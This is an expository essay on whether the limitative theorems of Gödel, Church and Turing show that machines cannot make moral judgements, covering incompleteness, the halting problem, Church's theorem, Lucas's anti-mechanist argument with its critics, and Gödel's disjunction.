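# Whether algorithms can make moral decisions: arguments from the theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing

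## What did Gödel, Church and Turing prove?

In the 1930s the logicians Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do certain tasks in logic and mathematics. An algorithm is a finite set of instructions that a person or a machine can follow step by step without using judgement, and computers work by running algorithms. Some philosophers and computer scientists have inferred from these results that a machine can never judge right and wrong. The theorems show only that no algorithm can do some task X, so anyone who draws this conclusion must also show that moral judgement requires doing X. If the conclusion is meant to set machines apart from people, they must also show that people can do X. Both claims depend on what X is, and therefore on exactly what the theorems prove.

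### From Leibniz to Hilbert

People hoped to answer moral questions by a mechanical method long before there were computers. Around 1300 the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull imagined a method for answering questions about God, the soul and the nature of goodness. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who demonstrated a calculating machine in London and Paris in 1673, took up the idea. He wanted to represent truths by numbers, so that reasoning would become arithmetic and people who disagreed could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Leibniz hoped that this would work as well for "Metaphysics, Physics, and Ethics" as for mathematics. He never made much progress with it.

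In the early twentieth century, the mathematician David Hilbert and his group at Göttingen revived the mathematical part of the project because Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in the ordinary way of reasoning about sets. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, by the science writer Wolchover, quotes the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein on Hilbert's response, which was to replace unreliable intuitions with a consistent and complete set of rules for manipulating symbols. Hilbert also wanted a mechanical method for telling whether any given statement follows from the rules. In 1921 his student Behmann approvingly described this as "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation".

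A formal system consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms and some rules of inference, all precise enough that an algorithm can check whether something is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. An inconsistent system is useless because, by the ordinary laws of logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. This is a stronger requirement than consistency, because a consistent system may still prove false statements.

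Some introductions, such as Charry's *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, define a complete system as one that proves every truth about its subject, rather than one that proves or disproves every statement. The difference doesn't matter for arithmetic, because either a statement or its negation is true, so a system that proves neither has missed a truth.

### Algorithms and the Church–Turing thesis

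Writing down an algorithm for a task proves that one exists, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers all possible algorithms. Until the mid-1930s, logicians had only an informal notion of a mechanical method. They understood it as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result after a finite number of steps. In principle, a person could follow them with only pencil and paper, and without insight or ingenuity. One example is the truth-table test of elementary logic, which checks whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever the facts may be. The test goes through every combination of truth and falsehood for the formula's parts, and a person can carry it out without knowing what the formula means.

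Turing made the notion of an algorithm exact in 1936 with an abstract model of a computer, now known as the Turing machine. It has a finite program and an unlimited paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine scans one square. The symbol on that square and the machine's current state determine what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next.

Turing arrived at this model by analysing how people calculate by rote. (In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did this for a living.) A human computer can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only a limited number of them at a glance, and passes through only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing argued that a machine with the same limits can do all of the human computer's work. He also described a universal machine, which reads any other machine's program from its tape and carries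 it out. One program can therefore be the input of another, and the main proofs about the limits of computation rely on this.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a step-by-step method. Most logicians think it cannot be strictly proved, because it equates an exact notion with an informal one, although Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that a proof is possible. The evidence for it is strong. Church had proposed two quite different definitions of calculability, other logicians added more, and all of them cover exactly the same functions as Turing's. The logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that this agreement does not rule out a systematic error, and he was right that several definitions can agree and all be too narrow. Turing's analysis of a person calculating by rote is therefore better evidence, because he argued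 directly from what such calculation involves. His analysis convinced Gödel, who had not been persuaded by Church's definitions.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns rote calculation by a human being. It is not a claim that the human mind is a Turing machine, or that no physical device could ever do more than a Turing machine. People often attribute both claims to Church and Turing, but each needs its own argument. The programs of existing digital computers, however, are algorithms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis counts ChatGPT as one, so these computers cannot do anything that no Turing machine can do.

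### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931, five years before Turing's analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents the first theorem as applying to every formal system F that is consistent, contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, and has axioms that an algorithm can list. Every such system is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement that F neither proves nor refutes.

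The theorem requires only a little arithmetic. Logicians usually take the minimum to be Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, such as the axiom that zero is not the successor of any number. The other conditions are also necessary. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete system, but no algorithm could list those axioms. An inconsistent system is also complete, but it is worthless because it proves everything.

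Gödel's proof turns facts about formulas and proofs into facts about numbers. It begins by assigning a number to each symbol. In Charry's example "1" has the number 31, "2" has 33, "+" has 35 and "=" has 37. To code the formula 1+1=2, one writes down the first five prime numbers, raises each of them to the number of the symbol in the corresponding place, and multiplies:

2³¹ × 3³⁵ × 5³¹ × 7³⁷ × 11³³

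The product is enormous, but factoring it recovers the formula, because every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and the same kind of coding assigns it a number.

Checking a proof in F is a mechanical task. Once formulas and proofs have numbers, the check becomes a calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to carry it out. There is therefore an arithmetical formula, Proof(x, y), which is true exactly when x is the number of a proof in F of the formula with the number y. F proves each particular instance of it that is true and refutes each one that is false. A further technique, which logicians call diagonalisation, yields for any property of numbers that F can express a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has the property. Gödel applied this to the property of being the number of an unprovable formula.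 The result is a sentence G for which F proves the following:

G if and only if there is no x such that Proof(x, the number of G).

This sentence, G, is the Gödel sentence of F. Suppose that F proves G. Then some number n codes the proof, and since proofs can be checked within F, F also proves that n codes a proof of G. So F proves that G has a proof. By the equivalence, F then proves the negation of G as well, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that no such proof exists.

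Gödel needed an assumption somewhat stronger than consistency to show that F does not refute G either. Roughly, F must not prove that a number with some checkable property exists when no such number exists. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

Popular accounts often paraphrase G as "this sentence is unprovable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompleteness advises caution with this paraphrase. The construction guarantees that G is true exactly when G is unprovable in F, but not that the two claims have the same meaning, and G itself is a very long statement of number theory. The proof establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, so anyone who wants to assert G outright needs a reason to believe that F is consistent. Much of the dispute over J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that Gödel's theorem shows minds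 are not machines concerns this condition.

A system can be consistent without being sound. For example, adding the negation of G to the axioms of F produces a system that is consistent, because F does not prove G, but has a false axiom.

The second theorem follows from the same reasoning. The argument that G is unprovable if F is consistent is elementary enough for F to reproduce, provided that F has slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it does not do if it is consistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

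This was a setback for Hilbert, who had wanted to prove strong mathematics consistent by simple means. But it does not imply that a system's consistency is unknowable. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, using a principle of induction that goes beyond that system. How convincing his proof is depends on how much one trusts that principle.

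### The halting problem

A program that prints a word and ends will stop, but one whose only instruction is to repeat itself will run forever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop when run on that input. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers all of them correctly, and undecidable otherwise. The halting problem is undecidable.

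Suppose that someone has written a predictor: a program H that takes any program p and any input x and, after a finite time, outputs either "halts" or "runs forever", always correctly. Then it is easy to write another program, C, that contains H as a part. C takes a program p as its input and does the following:

1. It runs H on the program p, with the text of p as p's input.
2. If the output of H is "halts", C goes into an endless loop.
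3. If the output of H is "runs forever", C stops at once.

When C runs on its own text, its first step is to use H to predict whether that same run will halt. If H outputs "halts", C loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no such program can exist.

The argument holds however fast H is and however much memory it has, and it applies to every programming language in which programs can take other programs as input. Rice's theorem, a later generalisation, shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

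The proof shows that any actual program H offered as a predictor fails on a program C built from it, but what C does can still be known by other means. Once H has given its output, an onlooker knows that C will do the opposite. Another predictor may well be right about C, though it will fail on a contrary program of its own. If H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none, it cannot give either answer about C without being wrong, so it goes on computing, and C, which has to wait for H's output, never halts. Anyone who knows that H makes no mistakes can work this out, although H never outputs the result. This closely resembles the case of the Gödel sentence, and a similar condition applies, since one has to know that H is reliable.

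Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the halting problem is not in that paper. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can tell whether a program will go on producing digits without end, and from this he derived that no algorithm can tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The self-referential argument about halting appeared in a textbook by Stephen Kleene in 1952, and the name "halting problem" in a book by Martin Davis in 1958. The printing problem and the halting problem are nearly the same, however, because one can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops. A method for predicting the symbol would then also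 predict the stop. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is reasonable to credit Turing with the result, with some qualification.

### Questions with a method for "yes" only

Half of the halting problem is easy, because running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does, although nobody can say in advance how long this will take. If a program never halts, the fact that it is still running never shows, on its own, that it will run forever. Classes of questions like this are semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

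Equations in whole numbers are another example. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four solutions in whole numbers, counting negative ones, and x² + y² = 3 has none. For any equation of this sort, with any number of unknowns, a computer can try all combinations of whole numbers one after another, and if there is a solution, it will find one. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no algorithm can tell in every case whether there is a solution. Hilbert had asked for such an algorithm in 1900.

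If both the "yes" and the "no" answers had such a method of confirmation, one could run the two methods side by side until one finished, and the class would be decidable. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. Many individual cases are still easy to confirm. A program that returns to exactly the same configuration will repeat itself endlessly, and an algorithm can detect this. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit whenever it finds a new pair. Whether it will print digits forever is an open question in number theory.

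Semi-decidability also connects halting with incompleteness. The theorems of a formal system are semi-decidable, because an algorithm can generate every possible proof until it finds one that proves a given statement. Suppose a formal system for arithmetic were both sound and complete. For any program and input, the language of arithmetic can express the statement that the program halts on that input. An algorithm could generate proofs until it proved either this statement or its negation. Because the system is complete, the algorithm would always reach an answer, and because the system is sound, the answer would be correct. This would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such system exists. This result is weaker than Gödel's first theorem as strengthened by Rosser, because it assumes soundness rather than only consistency.

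### Church's theorem

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the decision problem for first-order logic as the main problem of mathematical logic. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", applied to objects, their properties and the relations between them. The problem was to find a method for determining whether any given formula can be proved by logic alone. They expected such a method to exist. Church proved in 1936 that it does not, and Turing reached the same result independently a few months later.

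The proof can use the halting problem. Take any program with its input, and let S be the arithmetical statement that the program halts on that input. If it halts, the whole computation has a finite record, which Robinson arithmetic is strong enough to verify, and so it proves S. If the program does not halt, S is false, and Robinson arithmetic does not prove it, because its axioms are true. So Robinson arithmetic proves S exactly when the program halts. Since it has only seven axioms, one can join them into a single sentence A. Robinson arithmetic then proves S exactly when "if A, then S" is provable by logic alone. A decision procedure for first-order logic would therefore decide the halting problem. Turing's own proof was similar, but used the printing of a symbol in place of halting.

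Hilbert and Ackermann removed the sentence expecting a solution from the 1938 edition of their book. Parts of logic do have decision procedures, however. Truth tables give one for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and Leopold Löwenheim had shown in 1915 that the part of first-order logic that deals only with properties of things, not relations between them, is also decidable.

### How far the theorems reach

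Undecidability concerns whether a single algorithm can answer infinitely many questions. Any finite list of questions is decidable. For example, if we ask whether each of a thousand programs halts, the correct answers form a list of a thousand entries, each "yes" or "no", and a program that looks up the entries in that list answers every question correctly. Nobody may know which of the possible lists is correct, so the existence of such a program doesn't help someone who needs the answers, but the halting theorem is not the reason for this ignorance. For a single question, either the program that always outputs "yes" or the program that always outputs "no" decides it.

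Turing's and Church's results show that no method works for all cases, but they don't show that there is a case no method can solve. Methods that work for only some cases can still be very useful. For example, software engineers have tools that automatically prove that certain Windows device-driver routines will always finish. These tools don't contradict the halting theorem, because nobody claims that they work for every program. Engineers can also write in restricted languages that make it easy to prove that a program will finish in time.

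The word "undecidable" adds to the confusion, because logicians also use it for a single statement that a given system neither proves nor refutes. The Gödel sentence G of F is undecidable in this sense, but another system may prove or refute it. The simplest way to get a proof is to add G to F as a new axiom. A more interesting example comes from Reuben Goodstein, who proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually end at zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this theorem. Mathematicians do not consider it doubtful or unknowable, because Goodstein's proof, which uses stronger principles, is valid.

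A stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every further extension whose axioms an algorithm can list. Logicians disagree about how worrying this is. Rachael Alvir, one of the logicians Wolchover consulted, points out that Gödel denied in 1931 that his result contradicted Hilbert's standpoint, and that he often discussed an endless series of ever stronger systems in which every well-posed mathematical question might be answered. Panu Raatikainen, a philosopher at Tampere University, is less optimistic in the same article. He says that as mathematicians move to stronger axioms, their results gradually change from certain facts into increasingly uncertain hypotheses. Both can be right, because the theorems do not rule out Gödel's series of systems. But since one can prove any statement, even a false one, by adopting it as an axiom, a proof from new axioms is only as convincing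 as the axioms.

Whether a statement is provable depends on the formal system, but whether a function is computable does not depend on the formalism, as Gödel remarked in 1946. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, no new programming language or notation will make it possible to write an algorithm that solves the halting problem.

Finally, Gödel's theorems do not apply to theories that lack the necessary arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete and decidable. Thoralf Skolem obtained a similar result in 1930 for multiplication without addition. These are weak theories, but Alfred Tarski's examples of 1948 are not. He proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry. The real numbers include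 the whole numbers, but the language of Tarski's theory cannot single them out, so it cannot express the facts about whole numbers that Gödel's proof requires.

A theory that never mentions numbers also falls under the theorems if one can translate Robinson arithmetic into its vocabulary so that the translated axioms are provable in the theory. Set theory is the best-known case, since sets can represent numbers. A theory's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it is incomplete. A code of rules about promises and persons could in principle meet Gödel's conditions, while a code that includes a good deal of arithmetic with real numbers could fail to meet them.

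## Did Lucas show that a human mind can outdo any machine?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel's first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that some Turing machine could do everything a human mind can do. He read his argument to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. Emil Post claimed to have had a similar thought in 1924, and Turing discussed the argument in 1950 to answer it, according to *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, a survey by the Warsaw logician Krajewski (2020). Post came to regard the inference as invalid, and wrote that it shows only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can do. Lucas presented the argument as a proof, and most of the later debate has been about his version.

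### The argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned as follows:

1. Any machine that someone offers as a model of the mind corresponds to a formal system.
2. Minds can do arithmetic, so the model must do arithmetic too. If its system is consistent, the system therefore has a Gödel sentence, G.
3. The machine cannot prove G.
4. We can see that G is true.
5. So the mind can do something that this machine cannot do, and the mind is not this machine.

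Nothing here depends on which machine it is, so Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine at all.

Lucas held the first premise because a machine has only a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, a record of the machine's operation is a formal proof, and the statements it produces as true are theorems. A randomising device makes no difference as long as it only chooses between permitted steps. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, objects that a Turing machine has no Gödel sentence of its own. Its output stands for statements only under a code, and under different codes the same machine may correspond to very different systems, or to none. This objection corrects Lucas's argument without refuting it, because the mechanist can specify a code together with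 the machine.

Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's, and it applies to machines directly. Lucas (2003) explained why he had not used it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read at a conference in 1990. Turing's theorem shows that no machine can do a certain task, but it gives us no reason to think that people can. Lucas thought Gödel's theorem also gives us that reason, because we can recognise the unprovable sentence as true.

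Lucas also described the argument as a game. The mechanist first names a definite machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds this sentence to the machine as an axiom, he gets a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. He may also build in a routine that goes on adding Gödel sentences forever, but the new axioms all come from one finite rule, so this machine has a Gödel sentence too. Mechanism requires a single machine that matches the mind, so Lucas only has to answer each machine the mechanist names and doesn't need one sentence that defeats them all.

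### The moral motive

Lucas ended the 1961 paper by explaining why the question mattered to him. He wrote that philosophers had worried about mechanist determinism since Newton's time. It seemed that they had to either accept a scientific view of people as "determined automata, and not as autonomous moral agents" or protect morality by setting an arbitrary limit to what science could find out about the brain. Lucas thought that if no mechanical model of the mind can be complete, there is "room for morality" and scientists can still investigate whatever they like. He did not claim to have proved that we are free, and he admitted that many other arguments against human freedom remain.

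Lucas was defending the moral standing of people here. He did not argue that machines cannot judge right and wrong, and another part of his paper allows for machines that do. He accepted that we can build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it. Similarly, he pointed out, for any number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. If giving moral verdicts is one such piece of behaviour, Lucas's argument does not rule out a machine that gives the same verdicts as a person, even if the argument succeeds.

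### Putnam's objection

The standard objection is to the fourth premise, that we can see that G is true. Hilary Putnam published it in 1960, in reply to a similar argument in a popular book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Suppose a machine prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another. A person who has followed Gödel's proof knows that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true if the system is consistent. But the reasoning behind the second incompleteness theorem shows that the system proves this conditional too, so the machine will eventually print it. The person therefore outdoes the machine only if she has some reason, beyond Gödel's proof, to believe that the system is consistent.

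A person has a good argument that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules lead from truths only to truths, so the system is sound and therefore consistent. This argument goes beyond Peano arithmetic, but a stronger formal system, such as standard set theory, can prove both the consistency of Peano arithmetic and its Gödel sentence G. So a person who knows G is not the Peano machine, but she may still be a machine that corresponds to a stronger system. To rule that out, Lucas must be able to repeat his argument for the stronger system and for every other system that the mechanist could name.

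Our confidence that a system is consistent decreases as the systems get stronger. Raatikainen considers it practically beyond doubt that Robinson arithmetic is consistent, and almost as certain that Peano arithmetic is. He thinks the consistency of standard set theory can reasonably be doubted, and more so when mathematicians add axioms saying that enormous infinite sets exist. For some of these systems, the only evidence of consistency may be that they seem to describe a coherent idea and that nobody has found a contradiction yet. Krajewski gave the example of NF, a set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose consistency he described as unknown. Nobody could have learned whether the sentence expressing NF's consistency was true by following Gödel's proof more carefully.

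Lucas needs people to be able to see whether any given formal system is consistent, and Raatikainen shows how powerful that ability would be. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the eighteenth century, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose we add it to Robinson arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, a calculation in Robinson arithmetic can verify this, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Someone who could always see whether a system is consistent could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture without doing any work on prime numbers. She could use the same method to tell whether any given program runs forever, which would solve the halting problem. Raatikainen sees no reason to believe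 that people have such an ability.

In his retrospect, Lucas answered Putnam by arguing that a mechanist who seriously claims that his machine represents a mind must vouch for its consistency. Lucas would ask him whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says that it can, the machine is inconsistent and can prove anything, unlike a mind. If he says that it cannot, there is a sentence the machine cannot prove, so it is consistent and Lucas knows that its Gödel sentence is true. If the mechanist does not know the answer, Lucas says that he should find out.

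Lucas may be unable to find out whether a given machine is consistent. Krajewski points out that no algorithm can list all and only the consistent machines, and he argues that a mechanist who always had to identify them correctly would need more than mechanical powers, which Lucas set out to prove people have. Lucas had replied to a similar point that the lack of a general method means only that we cannot always tell, not that we can never tell. He is right, but his argument then applies only to machines whose consistency somebody has established, and if some machine does match the human mind, it may not be one of them.

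Relying on the mechanist's word raises another problem. If someone can tell Lucas that the system is consistent, someone can also tell the machine, which can then derive G from the conditional. Lucas's answer in 1961 was that a machine which takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine, with a new part added, whereas a conscious mind can reflect on itself without any new part. He acknowledged that his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery". This is a large concession, because people who already believe that conscious minds differ from machines in this way do not need Gödel's theorem, and the theorem gives other people no reason to believe it. In *Satan stultified*, his 1968 rejoinder to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) also granted that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises.

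### Could the mind be inconsistent?

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's challenge does not work against a machine that corresponds to such a system. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines of this kind, since they do contradict themselves.

Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and not part of how we normally operate. When we notice one, we give up one side of it. An inconsistent machine would affirm anything, but people are selective about what they affirm. He also considered a machine with a rule for hiding its contradictions. Whenever it proved both a statement and its negation, it would discard the one with the longer proof. Lucas objected that this machine would accept a form of argument in one case and reject it in another merely because the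 conclusion was inconvenient, and that we would call a person who did this irrational.

Being selective does not prove that we are consistent, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that in paraconsistent logics a contradiction does not imply everything. A person who reasoned in such a logic could hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything. The contradiction might also be so hard to find that nobody ever does. Gottlob Frege was as careful as any logician, and his system of logic turned out to be inconsistent.

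Lucas replied to the possibility of a hidden contradiction that we can decide to be consistent, meaning that we resolve to remove any contradiction we find. But this resolution does not ensure that we have found them all. In the retrospect he added that a mechanist who declares all minds inconsistent can no longer argue rationally for mechanism or for anything else. Krajewski rejects Lucas's argument but agrees with him here, and finds it very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent. He still does not think that anyone can rule it out, and Lucas must rule it out to have a proof.

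Raatikainen thinks this part of the debate is irrelevant. He is willing to count a statement as something people can prove with mathematical certainty only if it is true, which makes the statements people can prove consistent by definition. Lucas still has to show that people can recognise the consistency of any consistent formal system, and being consistent themselves does not give them that ability.

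### Whiteley's sentence

C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in the same journal a year later, in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He doubted that what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter, though he did not defend mechanism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his counterexample as the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he cannot consistently do what he is doing. So he cannot consistently assert it, and since that is all the sentence claims, it is true. Other people can assert it without contradicting themselves, but nobody would conclude from this that they have a different kind of mind from Lucas's.

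Lucas listed Whiteley's paper among the criticisms in his retrospect but did not answer it by name. His remarks there about the liar paradox suggest a reply. He wrote that we can dismiss "This statement is untrue" as viciously self-referential, because we do not know what the statement is until someone has made it, and nobody can make it without knowing what it is. Gödel avoided this problem by constructing his sentence out of arithmetic. Whiteley did not construct his this way, and "consistently assert" has no exact definition, so his sentence only loosely resembles a Gödel sentence.

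The objection can also be made without this odd sentence. Krajewski asks whether Lucas could prove his own Gödel sentence. In the game, Lucas and the machine are both tested on the machine's Gödel sentence. A fairer test would use each player's own. If Lucas is a machine, he has a Gödel sentence and will fail the test just as the other machine does. If he isn't, there may be no such sentence to give him, but the argument can't assume that he isn't a machine, because that is what it is meant to prove.

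### Lewis's objection

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis asked whether Lucas can always produce the sentences he needs. Lewis used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for Peano arithmetic plus all the Gödel sentences that Lucas's way of reasoning would justify. He granted that Lucas arithmetic is true and that no Turing machine could produce it, so a person who could produce all of it would not be a machine. But he saw no reason to believe that Lucas can tell in general whether a statement belongs to it. Lucas replied in 1970 that he needs to produce "only a small, relevant part" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

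One sentence is enough to defeat one machine, but each machine requires a different sentence, and Lucas must be able to find the right one for any machine the mechanist names. Lewis was questioning this general ability, so the reply does not answer his objection.

The difficulty grows as the mechanist strengthens his machine. After he has added an infinite series of Gödel sentences, he can add the Gödel sentence of the result, then another infinite series, and so on. Mathematicians number such stages with the transfinite ordinals, which continue after all the finite numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Church and Kleene proved that no algorithm can name all the ordinals that one would need. Douglas Hofstadter inferred in 1979 that every human being will also reach a point where he can no longer apply Gödel's method. Lucas replied that Hofstadter was assuming that minds have the same limits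 as machines, which is the point in dispute. He added that finding new names is the mechanist's problem, since the mind only has to take the next step. Lucas was right about Hofstadter's assumption, but the next step is easy only for someone who knows that the system reached so far is consistent, so Putnam's objection applies here too.

Krajewski has a more general argument, which does not depend on what people can or cannot see. Suppose Lucas has a method, which an algorithm can carry out, for answering every consistent machine with a sentence that the machine does not print. Gödel's way of constructing his sentences is such a method. Krajewski argues, in outline, that we can then build a machine, K, that applies the method to every machine and prints all the answers. The answer to K is one of the sentences K prints. But if K were consistent, the answer would be a sentence K does not print.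 So K is inconsistent, which means Lucas's answers, taken together, contradict each other.

Gödel's method goes wrong on inconsistent machines, because their Gödel sentences are false. Lucas could avoid this by applying the method only to consistent machines, but no algorithm can pick these out. To do so, he would need an ability that goes beyond any algorithm, which is what he was trying to prove that people have.

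Lucas did claim something like this ability. In the retrospect he divided his case into a "hard negative argument" against each particular machine and a "hand-waving positive argument" that one can always find another argument of the same sort. He thought that people who have understood a few refutations have "got the hang of" them and can handle new cases, even though nobody can write a program for doing so. The theorem does not show that people have this knack, though perhaps they do. It proves only that each consistent system has a Gödel sentence, not that people can always recognise that the sentence is true.

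### The idealised mathematician

The argument cannot be about actual people, because everything a person says in a lifetime makes up a finite list, as David Boyer pointed out in 1983, and a very simple program can print a finite list. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person could still do, not what he ends up doing. Critics also doubted that anyone could work out the Gödel sentence of a machine complicated enough to represent a mind. Lucas replied that other mathematicians could help. David Coder objected that most people do not understand Gödel's theorem. Lucas replied that these people are not machines either, though this is less obvious in their case.

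All these answers replace actual people with an idealised mathematician. Peter Koellner does so explicitly in a 2018 article on whether the mind can be mechanised, where he compares the mathematical output of an idealised human mind with that of an idealised finite machine. It is reasonable to give this mathematician unlimited time and memory and to assume she makes no slips, because a Turing machine also has unlimited memory and never breaks down.

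Lucas's mathematician must also be able to recognise that a system is consistent whenever it is. Extra time will not enable her to do so, because a search through a system's proofs will eventually reveal any contradiction but can never confirm that there is none. A finite list is enough to match everything that an actual person does, so Lucas has to idealise the mathematician. But the idealisation he needs gives her, by definition, an ability that no machine has.

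### How specialists judge the argument

Most specialists reject Lucas's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompleteness reports a "wide consensus" that arguments of this kind fail, and Krajewski describes this as the dominant view of Lucas's argument among mathematical logicians. Krajewski and Raatikainen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, are both critics themselves, but the logicians George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro have also published objections. Some philosophers have been sympathetic to the argument. Crispin Wright has endorsed related ideas from the standpoint of intuitionism, which identifies mathematical truth with informal provability.

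Lucas took comfort from the disagreement among his critics. He wrote in the retrospect that each of them attacked a different point and accepted the ones the others attacked. Krajewski concedes that there are two lines of attack with opposite assumptions. Some critics say that we may be consistent machines that cannot recognise their own consistency, and others say that we may be inconsistent machines. But the critics do not have to agree, because Lucas claimed to have proved that we are not machines, which requires him to exclude both possibilities, and he has not excluded either.

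Gödel's theorem does refute one version of mechanism. Raatikainen describes a mechanist who claims to know with mathematical certainty that a particular system F is consistent and proves exactly what people can prove. He could then prove the Gödel sentence of F with the same certainty, but F cannot prove that sentence, which contradicts his claim. A more cautious mechanist can believe that the mind is equivalent to some formal system without saying which one. He can even name the system, as long as he relies on empirical evidence and does not claim mathematical certainty, and a theory about how human minds work could hardly have any other kind of support.

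## Do Penrose's argument and Gödel's own conclusion do better?

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. On 26 December 1951, almost eight years before Lucas read his paper, Gödel gave the Gibbs Lecture at Brown University. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. He allowed that both might be true. Philosophers now call this either-or claim Gödel's disjunction, and Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact". The physicist Roger Penrose later tried to prove the first alternative on its own, in two books that revived the debate.

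### Gödel's disjunction

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out Gödel's reasoning with three collections of arithmetical statements. T contains all the true ones. K contains those that an idealised human mind could prove. F contains those that a particular formal system proves. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Assume that everything in K is true, so the idealised mind never proves a falsehood.
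2. Suppose that some Turing machine produces exactly the statements in K. Then there is a formal system for which F and K are the same.
3. This system proves only truths, so it is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove the true statement that it is consistent.
4. It cannot refute this statement either, because the negation is false and the system proves no falsehoods.
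5. Since F and K are the same, the mind can neither prove nor refute the statement, which is therefore absolutely undecidable.

So if the idealised mind is equivalent to a machine, some arithmetical truth is absolutely undecidable. This is the disjunction in another form. The undecidable truth need not be exotic, because one can restate it as the question of whether a certain equation has whole-number solutions.

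*On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus that the argument is definitive, and that nobody has compelling evidence for or against either half of its conclusion. But the argument is about an idealised mind, which Koellner describes as knowing every truth of first-order logic and never making a mistake. Most of those truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. In 2016 the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth published a theorem about computational models of mathematical reasoning, aiming to extend a conclusion like Gödel's to reasoners who sometimes make mistakes.

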